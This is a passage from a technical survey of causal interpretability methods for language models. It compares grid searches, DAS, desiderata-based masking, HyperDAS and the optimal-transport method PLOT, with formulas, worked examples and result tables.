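| *Interpretability at Scale* | Alpaca, 32 layers | Every fifth layer | From the first digit of the price to the end, plus one control |
| Mueller and colleagues, multiple choice | Gemma-2-2B, 26 layers | All | The last token and the letter of the correct option |
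| Chang and colleagues, multiple choice | Gemma-2-2B, 26 layers | All | The last token |

These choices are reasonable. By the final layer, the last token has to contain whatever determines the answer, and a quantity in the residual stream often persists for several layers, so testing every fifth one may be enough. But in the same studies, scores sometimes changed sharply between neighbouring sites. With 256 directions for each variable, Geiger and colleagues got scores on BERT of 67% at layer 7, 100% at layer 9 and 86% at layer 11. If they had tried only layers 7 and 11, they would have reported a decent match instead of a perfect one. On hierarchical equality, moving one layer reduced the score from 100% to 57%.

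Searching only some token positions can give a misleading account of how the network works. A search restricted to Alpaca's last token would still have found the comparisons with the price limits, but only in the later layers. The researcher might then have concluded that Alpaca compares the numbers just before it answers, when it seems to compare them earlier and copy the results. A search restricted to token 77 would have found much weaker evidence for the same variables.

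A high score at a tested site is still evidence for that site, even if the grid included few others. It doesn't show that the site is the best one or the first where the variable appears. Low scores could just mean that the variable is at a site left out of the grid. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran into this problem when looking for carries in a 7-billion-parameter language model that writes out its working for multi-digit sums.

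Dalton used pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that swapping the carry should change only that column's digit. Neither Boundless DAS nor swaps of whole vectors controlled the carry reliably. For the whole-vector swaps, Dalton tried different layers and lengths of text on a development set, then ran the main test at layer 27 on the eight tokens just before the model worked out the column. Dalton accepts that the failures could be due to the locations tested. The model might also store the carry non-linearly, or not use a carry as the hypothesis describes.

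A complete grid can still miss a variable, because training a rotation sometimes gets stuck on a poor set of directions when a better one exists at the same site. Wu and colleagues therefore train from three random starts at each site and keep the best result. Doing the same for Chang and colleagues' multiple-choice grid would mean training 1,560 rotations, which would take about 25 hours and still cover only a single token.

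## Learning the site by gradient descent: masks and hypernetworks

DAS adjusts the directions at a site, but the researcher has to choose the site first. Gradient descent can't make that choice directly, because a neuron or token is either in the swap or out of it. The number of directions is also discrete, so Boundless DAS learns it by allowing partial swaps during training and rounding them for testing. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) uses the same approach to select existing components or coordinates, and HyperDAS uses it to select token positions.

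### A gate on every component

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, used a mask to search all the layers of a language model at once. They studied LLaMA-13B on arithmetic problems that assign numbers to two variables, x and y, and then ask for their sum or difference. They hypothesized that some parts of the model copy the value of x to the last token before the model does the arithmetic. The candidates were the attention heads and MLPs in all 40 layers. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately. These 1,640 components form about 10^494 possible sets.

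Each component gets a gate $g$ between 0 and 1. During a swap, the component's output becomes

$$(1-g)\,v(b) + g\,v(s)$$

where $v(b)$ is its output in the base run and $v(s)$ is its output in the source run. A gate of 0 leaves the component alone, and a gate of 1 swaps it completely. Gradient descent adjusts all 1,640 gates together. A penalty on open gates keeps most of them closed. After training, the researchers round every gate to 0 or 1, which they found usually made little difference.

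The "desiderata" are lists of base and source inputs with the output that each swap should produce. Davies and colleagues used two lists to test for the value of x. In the list of sensitive pairs, the source gives x a different value, and the output should change to the source's answer. In the list of invariant pairs, the source turns addition into subtraction or the reverse, and the output should stay the same because x hasn't changed.

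Training on both lists opened the gates for nine attention heads in the middle layers and one MLP. On new problems, swapping these components gave the right first digit for 84% of sensitive pairs and 82% of invariant ones. The swap also worked on multiplication, which wasn't in the training problems.

Training only on the sensitive pairs opened the gates of ten MLPs instead, mostly in late layers. Swapping them scored 93% on sensitive pairs but only 11% on invariant ones. The researchers suggest that these MLPs write the final result, so the swap copies the source's whole answer, not just x. The search had located the wrong variable, but testing only on sensitive pairs would have made this look like the better result.

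The researchers fixed the token position in this search by swapping only what each component adds at the last token, but they did not have to choose a layer.

### Masks inside one vector

Later studies put the gates on the coordinates of a single activation vector. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, write the swap as

$$h \leftarrow (1-g)\odot h(b) + g\odot h(s), \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m_i/T}}$$

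Training adjusts one number $m_i$ per coordinate. The temperature $T$ works like $\beta$ in Boundless DAS. It falls from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$ during training, so the gates respond gradually at first and end up close to 0 or 1.

The loss combines agreement with the causal model and a sparsity penalty:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \sum_i g_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer gates open. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses a penalty of this form, but replaces the cross-entropy with the negative logit of the causal model's answer. Huang and colleagues write the penalty as the sum of the absolute values of the $m_i$. Taken literally, this penalty pulls gates towards one half rather than zero, because a gate with $m_i = 0$ is half open.

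A mask for one Gemma-2-2B vector has 2,304 numbers to learn, compared with 5.3 million entries in a full rotation matrix. A single training run searches all sets of coordinates and determines how many to include. Every training step still has to run the language model, so most of the compute saved over DAS comes from not needing a separate run for each size. On Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues measured about 35 seconds per thousand examples for DBM and 50 seconds for DAS with 128 directions. The researcher still has to tune $\lambda$ and train a new mask for each layer and token.

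A mask is also limited to the coordinates it starts with. The two-neuron network for "p and q" shows why this matters. Its neurons mix p and q at a 20-degree tilt, and a mask has one gate for each neuron, $g_1$ and $g_2$. Suppose a researcher wants to swap p. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the answer should become "true". With the base (1, 1) and the source (1, 0), it should stay "true". The scores after these two swaps are

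$$-1.20 + 0.94\,g_1 + 0.34\,g_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.08 + 0.34\,g_1 - 0.94\,g_2$$

and both have to be above zero. With $g_1$ fully open, the score on the left is positive only if $g_2$ is above 0.76, and the score on the right only if $g_2$ is below 0.45. Closing $g_1$ makes both conditions harder to meet. So no setting of the gates works, even a fractional one.

Swapping along the tilted direction works because it changes each neuron partly according to the difference in the other. A gate responds only to the difference in its own coordinate. If the researcher first rotated the two neurons' coordinates by 20 degrees, the mask would need only one open gate.

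### Neurons, principal components and sparse features

The result of a mask therefore depends on the basis, the set of coordinates used to write the vector. Researchers have used three kinds of basis.

Masking the raw coordinates, usually called neurons, assumes that the network stores the variable in some neurons that store no other variables.

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes activation vectors from many inputs and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Masking principal components assumes that the variable lies along some of these directions. Whether it does depends on the inputs as well as the network. In the two-neuron example, if p varies more than q and independently of it, the leading component is exactly the direction of p. If all four inputs are equally common, the neurons vary equally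 in every direction, so PCA can't identify the 20-degree tilt. The number of inputs also limits what a mask can select. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a mask over directions from a closely related calculation on 500 samples. These samples span at most 500 directions, so the mask can't select any part of the activation outside them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that represents each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary and rebuilds the vector from them. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers. The features don't have to be perpendicular, so the dictionary can include directions that the other two bases lack. Masking these features assumes that training on general text, without any causal model, has produced features that match the variable. SAEs also rebuild vectors imperfectly,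 and Huang and colleagues warn that the method becomes less faithful to the original network as this error grows.

Mueller and colleagues compared the three bases on the multiple-choice task. Their IIA scores for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Basis | Answer letter, average over layers | Answer letter, best layer | Answer position, average over layers | Answer position, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 84% | 99% | 63% | 84% |
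| Principal components | 57% | 96% | 52% | 81% |
| SAE features | 73% | 90% | 51% | 65% |

Across their tasks, neither principal components nor SAE features generally improved on neurons. They suspect PCA did badly here because they computed it from only about 100 examples. The shortfall is much smaller at the best layer, the one a researcher would use. Chang and colleagues tested the same three bases on the same model and found principal components the most accurate, so the ranking isn't settled even for one task. The SAE results are more consistent, with SAE features doing worse than the best alternative in both studies.

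### Separating the attributes of one entity

Mueller and colleagues took their task about cities from RAVEL, a benchmark for methods that try to change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. RAVEL has 23 attributes in total across cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, it includes time zone, latitude and longitude as well as country, continent and language.

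With "Tokyo is a large city" as the source, swapping the continent should change the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" but leave the answer to "People in Paris speak" as French. RAVEL scores these two requirements separately. Cause is the share of swaps that change the chosen attribute as intended, and Iso is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. Disentangle is their average, so, again, a handle that does nothing gets about 50.

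Ordinary DBM and DAS train only for Cause on this benchmark, so nothing stops them from including directions that also carry other attributes. Huang and colleagues added the other half of the requirement to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A' \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A')$$

Here $A$ is the attribute to swap, and $n$ is the number of other attributes. Each term is a cross-entropy. The Cause term rewards the source's value, and the Iso terms reward the base's original answers. They call the resulting methods multi-task DBM and multi-task DAS. For cities not used in training, with Llama2-7B as the target model, the scores were:

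| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBM | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| Multi-task DBM | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

Multi-task DAS has the best average because it disturbs other attributes much less, but it also changes the intended attribute less often than ordinary DAS. This makes the average misleading on verbs. Multi-task DAS had an Iso of 90.2 and a Cause of only 8.8 on new verbs, so its Disentangle score of 49.5 is about what an intervention that has no effect would get.

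Some attributes were hard to separate with any of the supervised methods, especially latitude from longitude and country from language. Since the methods use different training objectives, the difficulty could come from how Llama2-7B stores the attributes. A city's country also usually determines its language, so representing the two separately may do little to improve the model's predictions.

Huang and colleagues always swapped at the last token of the entity's name. They describe this as a simplification for setting baselines and expect the best methods to involve other tokens too.

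### How HyperDAS chooses tokens and directions

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, replace the hand-picked token with a learned choice. A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output configures another computation, which in this case is the swap. For each pair of prompts, HyperDAS works as follows:

1. The researcher describes the concept in words, such as "the country of a city", and runs the target model on a base, "Vienna is in", and a source, "I love Paris".
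2. A transformer with eight layers processes the description. At each layer, it can also draw on the target model's activations from both runs, at every layer and token. Its output is a single vector, $e$, which represents the concept.
3. HyperDAS uses $e$ to score every pairing of a base token with a source token, based on their activations at one layer of the target model. Each base token also gets a score for staying as it is. A softmax converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1.
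4. A small network converts $e$ into another vector, $v$, which determines the subspace to swap.
5. At each base token, HyperDAS mixes the source activations according to the weights and swaps the part of the result that lies in the subspace. The target model then runs its remaining layers.

In this example, HyperDAS should pair "nna", the last token of "Vienna", most strongly with "Paris", and the output should be "France". HyperDAS selects tokens separately for each pair of prompts, so no one has to write a rule in advance to handle names and prompts of different lengths.

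The subspace in step 4 comes from reflecting a set of perpendicular directions, $R'$, that all concepts share:

$$R = R'H, \qquad H = I - 2\,\frac{vv^{\top}}{v^{\top}v}$$

$H$ is a Householder transformation, which reflects vectors in a mirror perpendicular to $v$. In two dimensions, if $v = (1, -1)$, $H$ reflects the direction (1, 0) to (0, 1). Reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the new directions stay perpendicular. Sun and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions and chose 128 of the 4,096 available. Specifying an arbitrary subspace of that size would take 507,904 numbers, but specifying the direction of $v$ takes only 4,095, so the hypernetwork can adapt the subspace to a concept only to a limited extent.

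Training uses two losses. One is the cross-entropy on RAVEL pairs, where the right answer is the source's if the base asks about the described attribute and the base's own if it doesn't. The other discourages HyperDAS from copying one source token into many base tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} S_c\,\mathbb{1}[S_c > 1], \qquad S_c = \sum_b G_{b,c}$$

$G_{b,c}$ is the weight pairing base token $b$ with source token $c$, and $C$ is the number of source tokens. The sparsity loss is zero for a source token unless its weights add up to more than 1. Training uses only the cross-entropy loss for the first half, then gradually increases the sparsity loss's coefficient to 1.5. At test time, HyperDAS keeps a pairing only if its weight is the highest for both tokens. It makes a full swap for each pairing it keeps and leaves the other base tokens unchanged.

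The researcher still chooses the layer by hand. The hypernetwork draws on all the target model's layers to form $e$, but it intervenes at only one. Sun and colleagues trained it separately at every second layer for cities and reported the best layer between 10 and 15 in their main results. The researcher also has to choose which numbers of directions to try, so HyperDAS removes token positions from the grid search but leaves layers and numbers of directions.

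### Scores and training cost

The target model was Llama3-8B, and the baseline was multi-task DAS at the last token of the entity's name. The Disentangle scores, rounded to whole numbers, were:

| Entity type | Multi-task DAS | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 67 | 82 | 84 |
| Nobel laureates | 75 | 75 | 74 |
| Occupations | 69 | 75 | 68 |
| Physical objects | 91 | 95 | 96 |
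| Verbs | 77 | 96 | 63 |
| Average | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

The symmetric version must score base and source tokens the same way. Most of the improvement in the average comes from cities and verbs. For Nobel laureates and occupations, HyperDAS changed the intended attribute only about half the time, almost exactly as often as the baseline. These scores come from a separate hypernetwork for each entity type. A single hypernetwork for all five types averaged 80.7, still above the baseline, but a single symmetric one averaged only 54.8.

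HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as the multi-task DAS baseline for one pass through the training data for the country of a city (468,923 trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 193,833 trillion). But the multi-task DAS figure covers only one token position. If a researcher had to try three positions, multi-task DAS would need more computation than HyperDAS.

Which method needs less memory depends on whether the researcher trains all the attributes together. HyperDAS needs 52 GB on top of the 16 GB for Llama3-8B, however many attributes it covers. Multi-task DAS needs 4.1 GB for each attribute, so training all 23 together would take about 110 GB including the model, compared with 68 GB for HyperDAS. A researcher with less memory could train the multi-task DAS attributes one at a time. HyperDAS also used about 84,000 training examples for cities alone.

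### Finding information or putting it there

Sun and colleagues worry that a powerful enough hypernetwork could get the right outputs by steering the target model, adding information that the model wasn't using. A high score would then be a false positive. Any very flexible map carries this risk, but HyperDAS is especially vulnerable because it processes both prompts before selecting what to swap. They describe two ways training went wrong.

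One was a shortcut on the Iso half of the task. Suppose the description specifies latitude and the base is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of". The hypernetwork could detect from the base's activations that the prompt is about the country, and make no swap. The answer would correctly stay "Austria" even if the hypernetwork had never found a subspace for latitude. Sun and colleagues prevent this by hiding the base's activations from the hypernetwork, starting at the mention of the attribute.

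The other problem came from partial swaps. On occupations, the researchers trained three versions with different amounts of sparsity loss, and all of them scored about 94 when partial swaps were allowed at test time. The version without sparsity loss copied the entity's last token into most of the base's tokens, and the version with too much blended activations from all over the source. Both failed when swaps had to be one-to-one, so their scores with partial swaps were not evidence that HyperDAS had located anything. The sparsity loss and the one-to-one test are the main safeguards against this problem.

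The symmetric version of HyperDAS was introduced for a related reason. If a token holds the country, a researcher should be able to read the country from that token in the source and write it to the corresponding token in the base. For city names with three tokens, ordinary HyperDAS almost always read from the last token but tended to write to the second-to-last. The symmetric version used the last token for both. It did slightly better on cities, so the mismatch wasn't necessary there, but it scored 33 points lower on verbs. Ordinary HyperDAS's high verb score is therefore weaker evidence that each attribute has a single location. In late layers, ordinary HyperDAS often wrote to punctuation in prompts formatted as computer data. The model may use the information there, or the punctuation may just be a convenient place from which to change the output.

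Another concern is that the vector $e$, and therefore the subspace, can change between pairs of prompts, whereas DAS has to use the same subspace for every pair. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors $v$ for the same attribute were more similar to each other than to those for different attributes, which suggests that each attribute has a fairly stable subspace. They also removed the connections that let the transformer use the target model's activations while processing the description. Without them, $e$ depends only on the description, so every pair for an attribute shares one subspace. The score on cities fell from 82 to 76, still well above the baseline's 67, so most of the gain on cities doesn't depend on adapting the subspace to each pair.

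## Matching variables to sites by optimal transport

DAS, masks and HyperDAS all need many steps of gradient descent, but Chang and colleagues' method, PLOT, uses no gradients. It swaps every candidate site on the same pairs of inputs, records how the output changes, and matches each causal variable to the sites whose swaps have similar effects.

A researcher can compare a variable with a site by looking at how swapping each one affects the answer to the same question. They can't be compared directly because the answer position, for example, is a number from 1 to 4, while a site in Gemma-2-2B might be 512 coordinates of an activation vector.

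On a small network, PLOT considers all the sites in one round of matching. On a large one, it matches whole layers first and then smaller sites inside the layers it selects.

### Effect signatures

The effect of a swap is the output after it minus the output before it. For variable $i$, site $j$ and pair $t$,

$$\Delta^{\text{var}}_{i,t} = \phi\big(\text{causal model}(b_t;\ Z_i \leftarrow Z_i(s_t))\big) - \phi\big(\text{causal model}(b_t)\big)$$

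$$\Delta^{\text{site}}_{j,t} = \phi\big(\text{network}(b_t;\ \text{site } j \text{ swapped with } s_t)\big) - \phi\big(\text{network}(b_t)\big)$$

where $\phi$ writes an output as a list of numbers, with the same length for the causal model and the network.

For example, in hierarchical equality, let the base input be A, A, B, B and the source input be A, B, C, C. The answer to the base is "true", which the causal model writes as (0, 1), with the entry for "false" first. The left pair is unequal in the source, so swapping the left variable changes the answer to "false", or (1, 0), which is an effect of (1, −1). Swapping the right variable has an effect of (0, 0), because the right pair is equal in both inputs.

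For the network, $\phi$ gives the probabilities of the two answers. If swapping one neuron lowers the probability of "true" from 0.98 to 0.70, the effect is (0.28, −0.28). The answer is still "true", but the swap has moved the output in the same direction as swapping the left variable does.

A signature combines the effects from many pairs. On the hierarchical equality task, Chang and colleagues concatenate the effects of 1,000 pairs, so each variable and each neuron gets a vector of 2,000 numbers.

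On the multiple-choice task, they use 200 pairs and the network's scores for the 26 capital letters. They average the changes separately for the three kinds of source (reordered colours, new letters, or both), subtract the mean from each average and rescale it to length 1. Joining the three averages gives a signature of 78 numbers.

This compression loses information. If one swap moves the answer from B to C and another moves it from C to B, the two effects cancel in the average. Rescaling also removes the size of the effect, so a site that barely changes the letter scores can match a variable as closely as a site that changes them a lot.

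Chang and colleagues also tried signatures with one number per pair. For a variable, the number is 1 if the swap changes the causal model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. For a site, it measures how far the swap moves the network's probabilities over its whole vocabulary. One version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

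$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The signature contains $1 - e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which keeps each number between 0 and 1. Another version uses total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

These signatures record when the output changes but not what it changes to. Reordering the colours changes both the answer position and the answer letter, so the two variables' signatures differ only on pairs where the letters alone are new. A site could therefore match the answer position perfectly even if its swaps produced nonsense, as long as the output changed on the right pairs. Such a mismatch has to be detected later, when PLOT tests the matched sites by IIA.

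### The transport plan

Optimal transport looks for the cheapest way to move mass from one set of points to another. Here the points are the signatures, $u_i$ for the variables and $v_j$ for the sites, and the cost of matching a variable to a site is the squared distance between them:

$$C_{ij} = \lVert u_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

With $m$ variables and $n$ sites, each variable has a mass of $1/m$ to send out and each site has to receive $1/n$. The result is a table $\Pi$, called a coupling, in which $\Pi_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from variable $i$ to site $j$. PLOT chooses the coupling that solves

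$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\Pi_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\frac{\Pi_{ij}}{1/(mn)} \qquad \text{with}\quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = \frac1m,\quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = \frac1n$$

The term with $\varepsilon$ is a KL divergence from a table that spreads the mass evenly. A small $\varepsilon$ concentrates the mass on the best matches, and a large one spreads it more evenly.

Suppose two variables have signatures (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three sites have signatures (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8) and (0, 0). Site 1 clearly resembles variable 1 and site 2 resembles variable 2. Site 3 is idle, since swapping it never changes the output. The costs are:

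| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 (idle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Variable 2 | 1.62 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the coupling by rescaling a table. It starts from $K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, which is large where the cost is low. It then multiplies each row by a factor $p_i$ that gives the row the right total, and each column by a factor $q_j$ that does the same for the column:

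$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{1/m}{\sum_j K_{ij}\,q_j}, \qquad q_j \leftarrow \frac{1/n}{\sum_i K_{ij}\,p_i}$$

Correcting the columns disturbs the rows, so the algorithm alternates between the two until both are right. The coupling is then $\Pi_{ij} = p_i K_{ij} q_j$. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) traces these updates back to 1912 and credits Richard Sinkhorn with proving in 1964 that they converge. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) showed that they compute transport several orders of magnitude faster than standard solvers. That speed hardly matters for a table with two rows and 26 or 48 columns. PLOT benefits more from the smoothing, which produces graded weights over several sites.

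In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first row step gives each variable's mass almost entirely to the right site, and the idle site gets less than 0.01% of the total. But the column rule requires every site to receive a third. The first column step therefore multiplies the idle site's column by about 5,100. After more rounds, the algorithm settles on this coupling:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 (idle) |
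|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Variable 2 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

A smaller $\varepsilon$ wouldn't help, because the column totals rule out any arrangement with a lower transport cost. It can also make the computation fail. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a computer rounds both entries in the idle site's column to zero, and the column step then divides by zero. *Computational Optimal Transport* recommends working with logarithms to reduce this problem.

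### Letting sites go unmatched

The problem gets worse as the number of irrelevant sites grows. With two variables and 26 layers, each variable must send out half of the mass, but each layer can receive at most 1/26 of it, so each variable must spread its mass over at least 13 layers, even if only one of them matters. The best layers can all reach the 1/26 limit, so the coupling no longer shows which is best.

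The variables also have to share layers. If the same layer is the best match for both, sending more of one variable's mass there leaves less room for the other's, which then has to go to layers that match it badly. This may have happened on the multiple-choice task, where balanced transport matched the answer position to layer 6 in all five seeds and swaps there scored 0%.

Unbalanced transport replaces the strict totals with penalties for missing them. Chizat, Peyré and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Algorithms for Unbalanced Optimal Transport Problems*, extended Sinkhorn's algorithm to this case. PLOT relaxes only the totals for the sites. It keeps the rule that every variable sends out $1/m$ and adds the penalty

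$$\rho \sum_j c_j \log\frac{c_j}{1/n}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \Pi_{ij}$$

to the quantity it minimises. The row step stays the same, and the column step becomes

$$q_j \leftarrow \left(\frac{1/n}{\sum_i K_{ij}\,p_i}\right)^{\rho/(\rho+\varepsilon)}$$

A very large $\rho$ makes the exponent almost 1, which brings back the balanced method. With $\rho = \varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponent is one half. The first column step in the example then multiplies the idle site's column by about 72 instead of 5,100, and the coupling becomes:

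| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 (idle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 0.498 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Variable 2 | 0.000 | 0.497 | 0.003 |

The idle site now receives 0.6% of the mass. Its share rises to 5% at $\rho = 0.3$, 18% at $\rho = 1$ and 27% at $\rho = 3$. Chang and colleagues tried these four values of $\rho$ on the multiple-choice task, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in most experiments, and chose among them by testing the resulting handles.

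This one-sided version, also called semi-relaxed transport, suits problems where the totals are known on only one side. *CARROT* (2026) uses it to cluster the nodes of a graph, because cluster sizes are usually unknown. In PLOT, the number of sites that matter for each variable is unknown.

Relaxing the variables' totals too would let a variable that is easy to match take mass from one that is hard to match. Fixing those totals prevents this, but it also gives a variable a full row in the coupling even if the network doesn't represent it. If the causal model in the example also had a variable with signature (−1, 0), its transport costs would be 3.62 to site 1, 1.85 to site 2 and 1 to the idle site. No site resembles this variable, but it would still send out as much mass as the others, mostly to the idle site. The coupling therefore ranks sites for each variable but can't show that a variable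 is absent.

### From a coupling to a handle

A row of the coupling isn't yet a handle, because it doesn't determine how many sites to swap or how strongly. PLOT keeps the $K$ sites with the most mass in the row and rescales their weights to add up to 1:

$$w_j = \frac{\Pi_{ij}}{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{top } K} \Pi_{ik}}$$

It then swaps each of these sites with a strength of $\lambda w_j$:

$$h \leftarrow h(b) + \lambda\, w_j\, W_j W_j^{\top}\big(h(s) - h(b)\big)$$

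Choosing $K$ and $\lambda$ is called calibration. Chang and colleagues build handles with many combinations of the two, measure their IIA on a separate set of pairs and keep the best. The effect signatures don't change during this step. The reported score comes from a third set of pairs, which PLOT hasn't used for matching or calibration.

The separate test set is important because calibration tries so many handles. On the multiple-choice task, a search within one layer combines six site sizes, four values of $\rho$, five of $K$ and eight of $\lambda$, which gives up to 960 handles for each variable, although a limit on the total size rules some out. With only 200 calibration pairs, the best handle's score is probably partly due to luck. The calibration pairs on this task are also all sensitive, so calibration doesn't penalise a handle for changing answers that should stay the same.

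The strength $\lambda$ partly makes up for weights that are too small. In the balanced coupling above, keeping two sites for variable 1 gives site 1 a weight of two thirds and the idle site a weight of one third. Setting $\lambda = 1.5$ restores a full swap at site 1, and swapping the idle site alone has no effect.

It can also make up for a poor choice of directions. In the two-neuron network for "p and q", no mask gets all 16 pairs right, and copying the first neuron fails on one of them. With a strength of $\lambda$, the score on that pair is

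$$-1.20 + 0.94\,\lambda$$

and has to be above zero. A full swap isn't enough, but any $\lambda$ above about 1.28 is. Until $\lambda$ reaches about 1.91, the other 15 pairs stay right too. A single neuron can therefore score 100% with $\lambda = 1.5$, even though it also depends on q. Handles on ordinary neurons can do better than the masks in the last section suggest, but their success doesn't show that the neurons hold the variable alone.

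### Results on hierarchical equality

Chang and colleagues first tested PLOT on hierarchical equality. The candidate sites were all 48 hidden neurons, so a single balanced coupling with two rows and 48 columns covered all three layers at once. For comparison, they ran the full DAS search of 96 rotations. The averages over ten seeds were:

| | PLOT | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Left variable, sensitive pairs | 99.23% | 99.38% |
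| Left variable, invariant pairs | 99.88% | 99.98% |
| Right variable, sensitive pairs | 99.13% | 99.34% |
| Right variable, invariant pairs | 99.01% | 99.99% |
| Average IIA | 99.31% | 99.67% |
| Time | 3.94 seconds | 184.31 seconds |

PLOT was about 47 times faster than DAS and made roughly twice as many errors, though both error rates were below 1%. Most of the difference in errors comes from invariant pairs for the right variable, where PLOT changed the answer about 1% of the time and DAS almost never did. PLOT's average IIA also varied more across seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points compared with 0.2 for DAS.

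PLOT saves time by avoiding the search over layers and numbers of directions. DAS took about 1.9 seconds per rotation, so a researcher who already knew the right layer and number of directions could train one rotation for each variable in just under four seconds. PLOT takes about as long, but the researcher doesn't need to know either in advance.

The transport step takes little of the computation. Measuring the signatures takes 48,000 swaps, one for each combination of neuron and pair. Calibration then tests 3,072 settings, which combine two variables with six values of $\varepsilon$, 16 of $K$ and 16 of $\lambda$. This is practical because the network has only 850 trainable parameters. Testing thousands of settings on a language model would take much longer.

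In the one run that Chang and colleagues describe in detail, calibration chose six neurons with $\lambda = 6$ for one variable and five neurons with $\lambda = 5$ for the other. If the weights within each handle are roughly equal, which is likely in a balanced coupling that limits every entry to 1/48, each neuron gets a strength of about 1, and applying the handle amounts to copying five or six whole neurons. DAS used ten and four directions in the same run and scored slightly lower, 99.3% against PLOT's 99.55%.

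The result also depended on $\varepsilon$. IIA on sensitive pairs was about 99.6% with $\varepsilon$ fixed at any tested value between about 0.002 and 0.03, and 99.2% when calibration chose $\varepsilon$ from a list that ran up to 16. Accuracy was lowest near $\varepsilon = 8$ and partly recovered above that.

### Replacing transport with simpler matching

Once every variable and site has a signature, a researcher could rank the sites by how similar their signatures are to each variable's. Chang and colleagues tested two simpler ways of matching on the multiple-choice task, keeping the rest of the method the same.

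Cosine matching scores each site by the angle between its signature and the variable's:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{u_i^{\top} v_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

IIA matching doesn't use signatures. It swaps each site and uses the resulting IIA for the variable as the score. Both methods then turn the scores into weights with a softmax, separately for each variable:

$$\Pi_{ij} = \frac{e^{A_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{A_{ik}}}$$

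All the methods matched layers first and then blocks of ordinary coordinates inside the selected layers. The averages over five seeds were:

| Matching method | Signature | Answer position | Answer letter | Average IIA | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced transport | Letter scores | 76.3% | 90.3% | 83.3% | 49.1 |
| Cosine | Letter scores | 69.6% | 90.4% | 80.0% | 15.6 |
| Unbalanced transport | KL | 82.5% | 89.9% | 86.2% | 40.9 |
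| Cosine | KL | 75.8% | 90.3% | 83.05% | 16.5 |
| IIA matching | None | 78.5% | 92.1% | 85.3% | 23.8 |

Transport averaged about three points higher than cosine matching with both signatures. The entire advantage came from the answer position, where transport was nearly seven points ahead. The two methods were practically equal on the answer letter.

The evidence for this advantage is fairly weak. The standard deviation of these methods' average IIA across seeds was roughly two to five points. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between transport and cosine is about 2.8 points with the letter-score signature and 1.7 with the KL signature. Transport's lead of 0.9 points over IIA matching is smaller than its standard error.

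Changing the signature made about as much difference as changing the matching method. Cosine matching with the KL signature scored almost the same as transport with letter scores and took a third of the time. With transport, the total variation signature scored 84.4%, between the other two. But the KL signature's average fell below 1% when PLOT matched coordinate blocks in all layers at once, so it isn't always the better choice.

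Transport probably took longer because it has more settings to calibrate. Solving for a coupling this small takes almost no time, but PLOT needs a separate search over $K$ and $\lambda$ for the coupling at each of the four values of $\rho$. Cosine and IIA matching produce only one set of weights at each site size. Chang and colleagues don't report how cosine matching performs with an adjustable softmax, which would give it a chance similar to transport's to fit the calibration pairs.

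IIA matching has the advantage of ranking sites by the same measure that the final test uses, so Chang and colleagues regard it as a strong comparison. Its weakness is that IIA changes only when an answer flips. An effect signature can also register smaller shifts in the letter scores, so signatures should help more when the sites are small. This experiment doesn't test that case well, because calibration chose 512 to 1,152 of the 2,304 coordinates for each variable in the runs whose handles the paper lists.

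Chang and colleagues keep transport as the default because it matches all variables and sites in one problem with explicit constraints, can leave irrelevant sites unmatched, and has well-developed statistical and computational theory.

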